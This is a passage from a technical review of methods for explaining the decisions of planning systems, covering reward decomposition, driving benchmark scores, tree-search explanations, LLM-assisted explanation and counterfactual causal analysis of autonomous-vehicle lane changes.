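The disadvantages total 7. To find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them, the explanation system adds up the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 7. Progress alone gives 5, and adding the gap brings the sum to 9, so the explanation can leave out energy use.

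The system then mentions just enough disadvantages to show why it needed both advantages. Without the larger gap, the advantages would total 5. The loss of comfort alone does not exceed 5, but the losses in comfort and lane keeping together total 6, so the explanation includes both. The passenger would hear that changing lane gained progress and left a larger gap, which outweighed a rougher ride and the change of lane itself. If the chosen action is better on every component, both lists are empty, and the system should state that the action is better on every component.

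The idea goes back to Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. One of their systems recommended university courses, using predictions from the records of 14,000 students. Another decided when to prompt a person with dementia who was washing their hands. For each situation that carried a reward, they multiplied the reward by the expected number of times the plan would reach that situation. They then added these terms to the explanation, largest first, until the chosen action was sure to beat every other, even if everything left out turned out as badly as possible.

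The explanations were usually short. The handwashing system had 19 possible terms, but across 382 starting situations it never needed more than six, and in 236 of them it needed two or three. The course adviser needed only one term in 134 of 182 cases. Both systems tended to need more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

The wording was less successful. One explanation recommended a pair of courses because they would probably lead to the student completing six courses "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program used this last phrase, which sounds like a tie, whenever the recommended action led by less than a factor of two, so a student could not tell a tie from a substantial lead.

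Juozapaitis and colleagues also object to the worst-case assumption, because it makes explanations longer and replaces the disadvantages the system predicted with hypothetical ones that the user never sees. A faithful explanation should use the predicted disadvantages, because the system's choice depended on them. Khan and colleagues had also found that students kept asking why one option was better than another they preferred, so the researchers extended their program to show the same terms for both options.

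### An example from a driving score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that takes scenes from recorded driving, simulates a planner's chosen path for four seconds and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The score is called PDMS, for Predictive Driver Model Score, after the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed uses the same kind of score to choose among its own candidates. The formula is

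$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{Comfort}}{12}$$

| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a stationary object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable-area compliance) | 0 for leaving the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| TTC (time to collision) | 0 if the car ever comes so close that holding its speed and direction would soon cause a crash, otherwise 1 |
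| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a safe reference drive could cover |
| Comfort | Whether acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within set limits |

Some newer planners, such as the one that Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, describe, have a neural network predict these components. Here, assume that the planner calculates them from simulated movement. It has three candidates:

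| Candidate | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Action A keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and makes less progress. B goes faster and gets too close. C is like B, but it hits the other vehicle.

The planner chooses A. If the passenger asks why it didn't choose B, the components clearly explain the choice. Time to collision has a weight of 5 out of 12, so A gains 0.417 over B by keeping a safe distance. Progress has the same weight, and A scores 0.3 lower on it because it drives more slowly, which reduces its total by 0.125. The net difference is 0.292, which is the gap between the two scores.

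A passenger would need this expressed differently, for example in metres. If the reference drive covers 40 metres in the four seconds, then A covers 28 metres and B covers 40. The explanation could be that the car gave up 12 metres of progress because driving faster would have brought it too close to the vehicle ahead.

### Why multiplied conditions resist the method

Now suppose the passenger asks about C. The gap is 0.875, but there is no single correct way to divide it among the components.

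If we start from C and remove the collision, the score rises from 0 to 0.583. Restoring the safe distance then adds 0.417, and the slower progress subtracts 0.125. In this order, the collision accounts for 0.583 of the gap. If we instead restore the safe distance and slow the car down first, the score stays at 0 because the collision is still there. Removing the collision then adds the whole 0.875, so the safe distance accounts for none of the gap, compared with 0.417 in the first order.

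The problem is worse if C also leaves the road, because correcting either fault alone would leave the score at 0. A method that tested one change at a time would therefore attribute no effect to either fault. Partial penalties cause a similar problem. Hitting a stationary object halves the score, which lowers an otherwise perfect candidate's score by 0.5 but would lower B's by only 0.292. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but C's score is 0, which has no logarithm.

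Treating the multiplied components as conditions works better. The system can first report that C failed the collision condition, which alone gave it a score of 0. It can then recalculate C's score as if it had passed. That score is 0.583, still lower than A's 0.875, so the planner would have rejected C even without the collision. An explanation that mentions only the collision is therefore true but incomplete.

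The problem also affects averages over several possible futures. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, show that their extension of reward decomposition requires the components to combine linearly, as in a weighted sum. Suppose a candidate has two equally likely futures. In one it crashes but is otherwise perfect, and in the other it avoids a crash but earns 0.5 on the weighted components. It scores 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so its true average is 0.25. Averaging the components first gives 0.5 for avoiding a crash and 0.75 for the weighted components, which multiply to 0.375. *PlanWAM* (2026) and *S2Planner* (2026) warn that the same problem affects published benchmark results, which are averages over many scenes.

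NAVSIM's second version, described in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), multiplies four conditions instead of two, adding driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Treating these as conditions is sensible, since no amount of progress should make up for running a red light. But a bar chart of differences can explain less of the score when designers handle more of it this way.

### Explaining trade-offs in ordinary units

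David Garlan's group at Carnegie Mellon University explains whole plans instead of single actions. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), a robot has to cross a building quickly without bumping into things or disturbing people. The planner minimises a weighted sum of costs, so the additive method works. The researchers aim to describe each cost in terms a user can judge.

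The robot explains three kinds of cost in different ways. For events such as collisions, it reports the expected number. For quantities with a standard unit, such as travel time, it reports the amount. Intrusiveness has no standard unit. The designers can assign penalties for driving through private or semi-private areas, but the sum would mean nothing to a user, so the robot reports how often it expects each level of intrusion to occur, for example "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

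The program also has to find alternatives worth comparing with the original plan. For each cost, it plans again with the requirement that this cost be lower, such as a shorter travel time, while still trying to keep the other costs low. It looks for Pareto-optimal plans, in which no cost can be lowered without raising another. If the required improvement is too small, the alternative may be almost the same as the original plan and show little about the trade-off. If no plan can lower a particular cost, the robot reports that its plan is already the best possible for that cost.

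*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes a robot that plans to take corridor A, which takes two minutes and carries a 0.05 probability of collision. Corridor B would take one minute but raise the probability to 0.2. The robot explains that it rejected B because "the decrease in time is not worth the increase in probability of collision". In an experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants who received explanations of this kind were better at judging whether a robot's plan matched a given set of priorities.

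Comparing two actions on each part of the reward is more informative than naming only the winning consideration. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generate sentences such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." That is enough if the robot's reward depends only on distance. If the shortest route also passes close to pedestrians, the sentence leaves out what a listener would most want to know.

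### What a component really measures

A component's name can suggest more than the component measures. In NAVSIM, NC can be 1 even when there was a collision, because the benchmark ignores some collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, such as when another vehicle hits it while it is standing still. An explanation system that translated NC = 1 as "no collision" would sometimes be wrong.

B scored 0 on time to collision, a proxy for safe distance, because the car would soon have hit something if it had held its speed and direction. This is not a prediction that the car would crash. The score can drop to 0 when a car approaches a bend with a parked vehicle straight ahead, even if the planned path steers safely around the bend. In that case, "the car slowed to avoid a crash" would be a poor explanation.

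The progress score can be misleading because it is relative. *PlanWAM* describes it as normalised within the set of proposals. If so, removing the fastest candidate could raise the others' scores, although none of them would travel any further. An explanation that gives progress in metres avoids this confusion.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a more serious case of one component taking the place of another in Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft. The reward included a bonus for landing safely and a penalty for crashing. It also included "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for things such as moving slowly and being near the landing pad. Two of the programs learned to land reliably. But even close to the ground, the shaping rewards accounted for nearly all the differences between the actions they were choosing from, and the crash penalty hardly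 mattered.

According to the component values, the spacecraft fired its engine mainly because doing so would earn more of the rewards for speed and position, not to avoid crashing, as an observer might naturally assume. Earning those rewards usually leads to a safe landing, so the distinction rarely matters, but an engineer who knows about it can look for situations in which earning them doesn't lead to a safe landing.

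Sometimes a reward component explains almost nothing. Septon and colleagues trained a simulated car, called "Dazed and Confused", that earned 8 points for changing lanes, 5 for being in the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up. If a passenger asked why this car had changed lanes, the bar chart could truthfully show that changing lanes earned it a lot of points, but the passenger still wouldn't know what the manoeuvre was for.

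Designers don't always write rewards as separate components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the code for a reward function, rewrite it to return several numbers, and give each number a short name. An engineer can check that the numbers still add up to the original reward, but that check would not reveal a misleading name.

### Where the weights come from

Garlan's robot states that a minute saved is not worth the extra risk, but it doesn't explain why. The robot gave up a saving of one minute to avoid a 15-percentage-point rise in the probability of collision, so its weights must make a collision at least as bad as a delay of about 6.7 minutes. This is only a lower limit, and the true figure could be seven minutes or seven hundred. To find it, the user has to see the weights or ask about other trade-offs.

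NAVSIM's weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge. *NAVSIM* supports this choice by reporting that the top three entries in its competition would have kept their places with equal weights. This is evidence that the ranking of those planners is robust to the choice of weights, but it is weaker evidence about any single decision, because changes in individual choices can cancel out in an average.

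An explanation system can calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse a single decision. A beats B unless progress counts for more than three and a third times as much as time to collision. The two weights are equal, so A wins comfortably, and a passenger who cares somewhat more about speed has no reason to object. If a small change would have reversed the choice, the passenger should probably know that too. Garlan's group lists sensitivity to the weights among the questions it wants its tools to address. The group has also developed a way to set weights in which the people involved compare objectives in pairs and negotiate where they disagree, so an explanation could at least state who agreed to the trade-off.

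Weights that look reasonable can have strange implications. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests reward functions by comparing a successful drive, a crash and staying parked. It calculates the mix of successes and crashes at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked equally. Under one published reward function, driving scored higher than staying parked as long as there was more than one success for every three crashes. On the paper's assumptions, that threshold amounts to a crash about every 0.83 kilometres. A bar chart of the reward's parts for one of that car's decisions might not reveal the problem.

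The invented reward for the lane change behind a slowing vehicle has a similar problem. It gives one point for every ten metres travelled and deducts 100 points for a crash, so a crash counts the same as losing a kilometre of progress. Few passengers would realise from the component differences that the car had accepted an extra one per cent chance of crashing to travel 40 metres further.

We also can't read a system's priorities directly from its reward weights. In the Pacman game that Septon and colleagues used, eating a pill earned 1 point and eating a ghost earned between 20 and 160. With those rewards unchanged, the program concentrated on the pills because there were so many. The influence of each reward depends on its size multiplied by its predicted frequency, and the component values measure this product.

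### When and how the reward arrives

Even a correct set of components can leave out differences that people care about. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can go up to collect a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to collect four coins worth 1 point each. Later rewards count for slightly less, so going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. The totals are close, and splitting them into coins and treasure would show what the drone expects to collect but not when.

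Towers and colleagues split the value by time step instead:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down only because most of the coins come sooner on that route. Someone who is happy to wait might reasonably prefer the other one. To get these numbers from a program that doesn't simulate, the researchers had to retrain it to predict each of the next several rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards.

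Ruggeri and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving each reward component its own value at each future step. They considered taking these values from a learned forward model but decided against it, because small errors build up over a long rollout and a limited number of samples can miss possible outcomes. Those are good reasons if the aim is to predict what will happen. But if a planner chose an action using such rollouts, a faithful explanation has to use the same rollouts, including their errors. The engineer can see when rewards arrive from the reward at each simulated step.

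Averages also hide how likely an outcome is. In the lane-change example, a 2 per cent chance of a crash lowered the score by 2 points. A scrape against the kerb that was certain to happen could also lower it by 2 points, and if both counted as collisions, their bars would look identical. Ruggeri and colleagues' method can report the probability of a particular event at each step, which would distinguish the two. A planner that samples many futures could do the same by counting how many end in a crash.

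## How can a search tree answer "why this action?" and "why not that one?"

A search tree can hold thousands of simulated futures, too many for anyone to read. Baier and Kaisers explain a program's board-game moves from its search tree in two steps. First, tree simplification selects the few branches that bear on the question. If a player asks why the program prefers the move d3 to b4, the smallest useful tree contains the current position, the two moves and the positions they lead to. Subtree summarisation then condenses everything the search found below those branches.

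For the summary, the programmer lists in advance good and bad events that a player would recognise, such as losing a particular piece. The system counts how often each event occurred in the simulations that follow each move. If the player lost the piece in 60 per cent of simulations after b4 but only 20 per cent after d3, a beginner can see why d3 is better without knowing what a value of 0.58 means. Many of the simulated moves are weak or random, so these percentages don't quite forecast what would happen in a well-played game, where the piece might be safe.

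An explanation also has to cover enough of the moves that follow. *Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) compares explanations drawn from different parts of the tree, using SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks and a group of *n* blocks earns (*n* − 2)² points. In one position the program recommended a move called F11. An explanation based on that move alone stated that it had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and had been evaluated 3,307,849 times. An explanation that followed the planned sequence of moves was more informative. It showed that F11 created a group of 37 blocks, which would grow to 40 before the player removed it two moves later for 1,444 of the 1,481 points.

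Sironi and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the explanations. Those that gave only statistics for the recommended move scored 2.05 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that compared it with the alternatives and described the board scored 4.00. Each type of explanation came with a different board, which may account for some of the gap.

### Asking about a move

One of several commands in Baier and Kaisers' program, "explain decision", gives a three-part answer. The first part shows the predicted next moves, called the principal variation, along with the main alternatives at each step. The wording depends on how certain the estimates are, so the program may describe one move as "definitely worse", another as "probably worse" and a third as possibly equal to the best.

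The second part describes the position as a whole. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the program shows each side's most likely winning lines and a heatmap of the squares that matter most. In Breakthrough, where each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board, it shows how strongly each piece's survival correlates with winning. However, a piece may tend to survive in won games only because the winner didn't need to risk it, and then protecting it would not help.

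The third part compares the chosen move with all the others combined. In Breakthrough, for example, it shows how the move changes each piece's chance of capture. If most of the alternatives are terrible, this comparison can make the chosen move look good even when one alternative is just as strong.

The "why not" command avoids this by comparing the chosen move with a single alternative. The program shows the most likely continuation after each move, then compares the two continuations on the same features. With "explore", the player can step through the tree, choosing moves for both sides, and ask either question about any position. Near the ends of the branches, the answers are based on only a few simulations.

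Answering either question requires the tree from the actual decision. Baier and Kaisers point out that two runs of MCTS on the same problem may build different trees and choose different actions. An engineer who reruns the search after an accident may therefore explain a decision the planner never made.

### An answer that rests on five simulations

Suppose a robot's planner can go left, go right or stop. It runs 100 simulations, with results between 0 and 1.

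| Action | Simulations | Mean result | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70 | 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Right | 25 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.74 |
| Stop | 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.76 |

Each range is the mean plus or minus 2*s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of simulations and *s*, the typical spread of individual results, is 0.4. The ranges are only a guide, because the formula assumes independent simulations and is unreliable for a sample of five.

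The planner goes left, which has both the most visits and the highest mean score, 0.62. The lower mean for stopping, 0.40, is only a tentative answer to "why didn't it stop?" because a few more simulations could change it a lot. If the next three simulations of stopping all scored 1, its mean would rise to 0.625, above the current mean for going left. Three scores of 1 for going left would raise its mean only to 0.64.

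The planner is unlikely to run those three simulations. With the UCB1 constant *c* set to 0.2, the totals are 0.67 for left, 0.67 for right and 0.59 for stop, so the search keeps returning to left and right. If the means stayed the same, it would not try stopping again until it had run about 1,100 simulations in all. Baier and Kaisers note that MCTS can ignore an action for a long time just because a rival got "luckier" in its first few samples.

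The figure of 0.40 is also probably too low. When the search first tries an action, it has little information about which actions should follow, so its early simulations often continue badly. It has had 70 simulations to find good follow-up actions for going left, but only five for stopping, which is mostly too few.

A faithful answer to "why not stop?" is that the planner simulated stopping five times, got poor results and spent the rest of its time on other actions. Answering that stopping would have been worse is much riskier, because that is a prediction about what would have happened, and five simulations are weak evidence for it. For "why not right?", the planner has more evidence, but it shows that left and right are nearly equal, so an explanation that presented going left as clearly better would be misleading.

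### Searching further before answering

An explanation system can get better evidence by running more simulations of the foil before it answers. Researchers call this targeted expansion. Baier and Kaisers' "think about" command does this for any move the player names. The program then reports whether the extra search changed its recommendation and compares the two moves again.

Suppose the robot's planner runs 195 more simulations of stopping. If the mean over all 200 is 0.41, the range narrows to about 0.35 to 0.47, and stopping is very probably worse, according to the forward model. If the mean is 0.68, the original search may well have missed a better action. The planner should then run more simulations of going left too, because the mean for going left could also rise.

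In either case, the planner did not have this evidence when it chose. "The robot didn't stop because stopping scored only 0.41 in 200 simulations" would be false, because the planner had simulated stopping only five times by then. A good answer would be "Stopping did poorly in the five simulations the planner had run, and a later search confirmed that it was worse." The engineer also has to store the new simulations separately from the original tree so that they don't overwrite the record of the decision.

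Sometimes the original tree contains no useful answer. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when the student could capture the enemy queen. The capture leads to a bad exchange, but the program's chess knowledge kept it from searching that move, so the exchange the student needs to see isn't in the tree. A new search that favours capturing the queen could show what goes wrong, or it could show that the student was right.

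Baier and Kaisers warn against judging the original search too harshly in that second case, because a search with limited time has to ignore most possibilities. The robot's planner could run only 100 simulations, so five poor results may have been a sensible reason to simulate other actions instead.

Players can also influence the search directly. With "expect response", a player tells the program that the opponent will always answer a certain move in a certain way, and the program searches again on that assumption. With "search together", the program pauses at important positions and prompts the player for what to do there. If the recommendation changes, the explanation has to include the player's advice as one of the causes.

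### Learning more from each simulation

Extra simulations take time, which a moving car or robot may not have. Programmers have developed many extensions to MCTS that extract more information from each simulation, mainly to make programs play better. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) use this information for explanations in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*. Their program works with Ludii, a system containing more than 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge.

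One extension of tree search tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move. Once the two are equal, the search has proved the result, and the number of simulations no longer matters. In one Connect Four position, the search had already proved that a move loses, even though its only five simulations had a mean of 0.2 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). An explanation system that used only the mean and the number of simulations could have described the move as a reasonable option.

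Another extension records the average result of a move across all simulations, whatever the position. A related one does the same for each pair of a move and its reply. In a game of Breakthrough, the program chose E4-D5, whose general average was 0.28, well below the 0.50 of an alternative, C6-B7. As a reply to the opponent's last move, however, E4-D5 averaged 0.72 and C6-B7 averaged 0.48. The program can therefore explain that E4-D5 is usually a mediocre move but a very good reply to the opponent's last one.

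A third statistic, AMAF ("all moves as first"), credits a move with the results of simulations in which it came later, as well as those that began with it. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program began only five simulations with the move K14, which gave it an estimated 20 per cent chance of winning. The AMAF estimate, from 1,090 simulations, was about 51 per cent, but it measures how good it is to play K14 at some point rather than now.

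An explanation that leaves out visit counts can contradict itself, as Kowalski and colleagues' explanation of the same Gomoku position does. Their explanation lists 89 of the 221 available moves as a "highly likely win", yet it calls the position balanced and recommends K12, with an estimated 55 per cent chance of winning. It also gives M14 a win probability 45 percentage points higher than K12's, which would make M14 a certain win.

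The program probably simulated M14 only a few times and happened to win every time. K12 received 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations, which left an average of 16 for each of the other moves. If M14's perfect record were a reliable estimate of its strength, playing K12 would be a blunder. The explanation attributes the choice of K12 to M14's slightly lower AMAF score. That score may have steered the search, but a player also needs to know how little evidence there was for the perfect record.

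Like visit counts, these statistics are reasons for a choice only if they influenced it. A player may still learn something about the game from a move's general average, even if the program never used that average.

### Translating questions into logic

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for dispatchers in paratransit, an on-demand service mainly for people who can't use ordinary buses. When a passenger requests a trip, the planner uses MCTS to assign it to a vehicle, taking into account requests that might come in later. A dispatcher is unlikely to want to browse the resulting search tree.

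The dispatcher asks a question by filling in the blanks of a template, such as whether a certain passenger will arrive late. The system translates it into computation tree logic, a formal language for describing branching futures. In this language, A means "in every future" and E means "in at least one". G means "at every point" and F means "eventually". The formula for a punctual arrival is

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_{\text{allowed}})$$

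Here *t*<sub>est</sub> is the estimated arrival time, *t*<sub>d</sub> is the requested one and *t*<sub>allowed</sub> is the permitted delay. The system checks every state in the tree against the formula, notes each violation and fills in another template with the results. In the paper's example, the planner simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger was late in about 10 per cent of them. The delay ranged from 19 to 27 minutes and averaged 23, mainly because the vehicle would make about four other stops first.

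When a dispatcher asks why the planner didn't choose another vehicle, the system first checks fixed constraints, such as the number of seats. If the vehicle is already full, that settles the question, however few simulations the planner ran. If the vehicle satisfies the constraints, the system compares punctuality. The dispatcher can also ask for more about a neglected vehicle, and the system then runs targeted expansion on it.

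The logical check is exact, but "every future" means only every future in the tree. Suppose a passenger would be late in 10 per cent of possible futures. Five independent simulations have a 59 per cent chance of containing no late arrivals, while 70 have less than a 0.1 per cent chance. A vehicle is therefore more likely to pass the test "never late" if the planner has simulated it only a few times. The system should report the percentage of late arrivals together with the number of simulations.

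Translating the question into a formula correctly is also harder than it looks. An and colleagues give two formulas for whether a passenger will arrive too late. The first is true only if the passenger is late in every future, and the second only if the passenger is on time in every future. When the passenger is late in 10 per cent of futures, both are false. A system that answered only yes or no would then reassure the dispatcher if it used the first formula and alarm them if it used the second.

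*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets dispatchers ask about decisions in their own words. A language model assigns each question to one of 26 types and writes the matching logical expression. Ordinary code then computes the answer. For simple questions it looks up a value at one point in the tree, and for harder ones it averages over many points or compares two branches. Finally, a language model puts the result into words.

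The researchers tested this on 620 questions, using an automatic measure of factual consistency. On the first attempt, GPT-4o alone scored 42 per cent, and the full system, built on GPT-4, scored 72 per cent. With Llama 3.1, the score rose from 26 to 68 per cent. These models are now old, and the test does not separate the benefit of logic from the benefit of giving the model the right evidence. Even when the calculation is exact, the explanation can still be inaccurate, because a language model interprets the question and writes the answer. The next version, *LogiEx* (2026), can also start a new search to answer a "what if" question.

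### Letting a language model read the tree

Logic-based systems need an expert to define the question types, variables and calculations, and to revise them when the planning problem changes. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this work in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* by giving the evidence from the tree directly to a language model, Llama 3.3.

The system first saves the tree, including its states, actions, visit counts and values. The language model then identifies the type of question the user asked and the state, action or sequence of actions it concerns. A set of rules, with a person involved, determines whether the tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. Finally, the language model writes the explanation.

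The researchers tested the system on FrozenLake, a small game in which a character tries to cross a grid of slippery ice to a goal without sliding into a hole. They wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree.

| Task | Correct | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the type of question | 18 of 21 | 85.7 |
| Identifying the state | 20 of 21 | 95.2 |
| Identifying the action | 15 of 21 | 71.4 |
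| Identifying the sequence of actions | 19 of 21 | 90.5 |
| Judging whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 | 100 |
| Mentioning all the key evidence in the answer | 15 of 21 | 71.4 |

The errors in identifying actions are the most worrying for "why not" questions. If the model picks the wrong alternative action, the planner may run its extra simulations on the wrong branch, and the user may get a well-supported answer to a question they didn't ask. Lu and colleagues did not test targeted expansion separately. The percentages are also very rough because they come from only 21 questions about one simple game.

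For the last row of the table, the researchers checked only whether each answer mentioned the chosen action, the action the user asked about and the risk. An answer could mention all three and still describe them incorrectly.

In the published sample answer, the user asks why the character went left. The answer correctly begins with the average values, which are −0.733 for left, −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. It then explains that the planner rejected down and right because of their high risks, 34.1 per cent for down and 60.0 per cent for right. But a data list later in the same answer gives the risk of going down as 78.4 per cent and the risk of going left as 58.4 per cent.

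The argument makes sense if the risk of going down is 78.4 per cent, but not if it is 34.1 per cent, which would make down much safer than the action the planner chose. Even with the higher figure, left is only 1.6 percentage points less risky than right, which is hardly enough to call one promising and the other too dangerous. The answer also states that left had the highest value of all the possible actions, but it never mentions going up. Lu and colleagues point out that the answer covers only two alternatives, and that users can't tell whether the missing action was unavailable, underexplored or left out of the answer. They do not mention the contradictory risk figures. The answer gives a visit count for left, 363, but none for the alternatives, so a reader can't tell whether the search explored them too little.

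Readers may not notice such mistakes. Sironi and colleagues' survey included one deceptive explanation that gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. The participants, most of them AI experts, rated its usefulness at 3.45 out of 5, while genuine explanations that contained only statistics averaged 2.47. The researchers suspect that the deceptive explanation's length and detail distracted people from checking whether it made sense.

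A program could catch the wrong risk figure by comparing every number in the text with the saved tree. It could also prevent the error by inserting the numbers itself, as the templates in An and colleagues' first system do, and leaving only the wording to the language model. To catch the missing action, it would need a list of all available actions and a rule that the answer must account for each one.

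## How can new simulations show what caused a decision?

A planner's saved scores rank its candidates but don't show which features of the situation produced the ranking. In the lane-change example, following the other vehicle would lose progress, which could be because that vehicle was braking, because it was slow or because the gap was short. All three conditions were the same for every candidate, so subtracting one candidate's score from another's can't separate their effects.

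An engineer can separate the possible causes of a decision by counterfactual simulation, changing one of them and running the planner again. Each rerun tests only one change, and there are more possible changes than anyone could simulate, so someone has to decide which ones to try and how to turn the results into a short list of causes. Some researchers have based these choices on how people pick out causes.

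### How people choose one cause among many

A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people say the lightning caused it. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain this with the counterfactual effect size model. According to the model, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge how strongly the possible cause correlates with the outcome across them. In these imagined cases, fires mostly happen when lightning strikes, while oxygen is nearly always present whether or not there is a fire.

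People tend to imagine variants that are likely and also close to what really happened. In the model, each feature of the situation keeps its real value with probability *s*. Otherwise, the model draws a new value according to how common each value is. If the real value has an ordinary probability *p*, it therefore appears in this share of the variants:

$$s + (1-s)\,p$$

An *s* of 0.73 fitted people's judgements best.

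Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. One in ten balls in the first box is coloured, and four in ten in the second. She draws two coloured balls and wins. With *s* at 0.73, she draws a coloured ball from the first box in 76 per cent of variants and from the second in 84 per cent. Drawing a coloured ball has a correlation with winning of 0.75 for the first box and 0.58 for the second. The model therefore predicts that people will give more credit to the first draw, which was less likely to produce a coloured ball, even though Alice needed both.

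Quillien and Lucas tested the idea with three boxes of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. A player needed two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three coloured balls, participants rated the draw from the box with 10 as the main cause of the win, at 6.5 out of 9, against 5.5 for the box with one. When the player drew a black ball from the box with 19, the order reversed, with 7.7 for the box with one coloured ball and 6.4 for the box with 10. The rules and probabilities were the same both times, so participants must have considered what actually happened.

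The details of the theory are not settled. In another of the experiments, a rival model, which weighs how necessary and how sufficient a cause was, fitted the data slightly better. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) found that a newer model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones.

### Replaying a lane change

Gyevnar and colleagues based their explanation system, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), on the counterfactual effect size model. They used CEMA to explain decisions made by IGP2, the tree-search planner described earlier.

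When a passenger asks why the ego vehicle changed lane, CEMA rolls the recorded scene back to a moment before the lane change and simulates the traffic forward *K* times. Each time, it samples the other vehicles' goals and routes from IGP2's predictions. As a result, the vehicle ahead slows down in only some simulations, and the ego vehicle changes lane in only some. For each simulation, CEMA records the ego vehicle's reward components and whether it changed lane.

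CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason. Teleological reasons give the purpose of an action, such as arriving sooner, while mechanistic reasons give what brought it about, such as another vehicle slowing down. This distinction goes back to Aristotle.

To find the purpose, CEMA divides the variants into those with the lane change and those without. For each reward component *i*, it subtracts one group's average from the other's:

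$$\Delta_i = \bar{r}_i(\text{with the action}) - \bar{r}_i(\text{without it})$$

The explanation starts with the component that has the largest difference, positive or negative. This method resembles reward decomposition, but it compares two groups of simulated futures instead of two candidates' scores from the original search.

To find the mechanism, CEMA rolls the scene back further, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action, so that the variants also differ in what happened before the lane change. It describes each vehicle's behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as whether the vehicle slows down, stops, is slower than the ego vehicle or performs a particular manoeuvre. It records these features separately for the periods before and after the lane change begins, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different times. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple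 statistical model that uses a weighted sum of the features to predict whether the ego vehicle changed lane. CEMA reports the features with the largest weights as the causes.

Suppose 100 variants gave these invented results:

| Vehicle ahead | Variants | Ego vehicle changes lane |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Holds its speed | 30 | 6 (20%) |

Slowing down would receive a large weight. If the car changed lane in about 69 per cent of variants whether or not a lorry on the other side of the road braked, the lorry's braking would receive almost no weight.

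In the lane-change conversation described earlier, CEMA first gives the purpose of the lane change, which is to reach the goal sooner. It then gives the mechanism, which is that the vehicle that cut in "will be slower than us". When the passenger asks why again, CEMA answers that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right. The passenger then asks what would have happened if the other vehicle hadn't cut in. CEMA finds a simulated variant in which it didn't, and answers that the car would have gone straight on.

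The passenger can stop asking questions at any point and doesn't have to hear the full causal explanation. But the researchers translated each question into a machine-readable form by hand, and a rule-based program composed the sentences. The conversation therefore shows how well CEMA selects causes, but not how well it interprets questions.

### How well CEMA worked

Gyevnar and colleagues used 100 variants per question in four scenes from IGP2's original tests: the lane change, a turn at a junction, a roundabout and a merge into a queue of cars. In all four, the causes CEMA found matched explanations that IGP2's designers had written. In the merging scene, it correctly identified the main cause as another vehicle stopping to leave a gap. The designers know how the planner works, so a match with their explanations is better evidence than a passenger's approval. However, the test covered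 only four scenes, and some of the designers also worked on CEMA.

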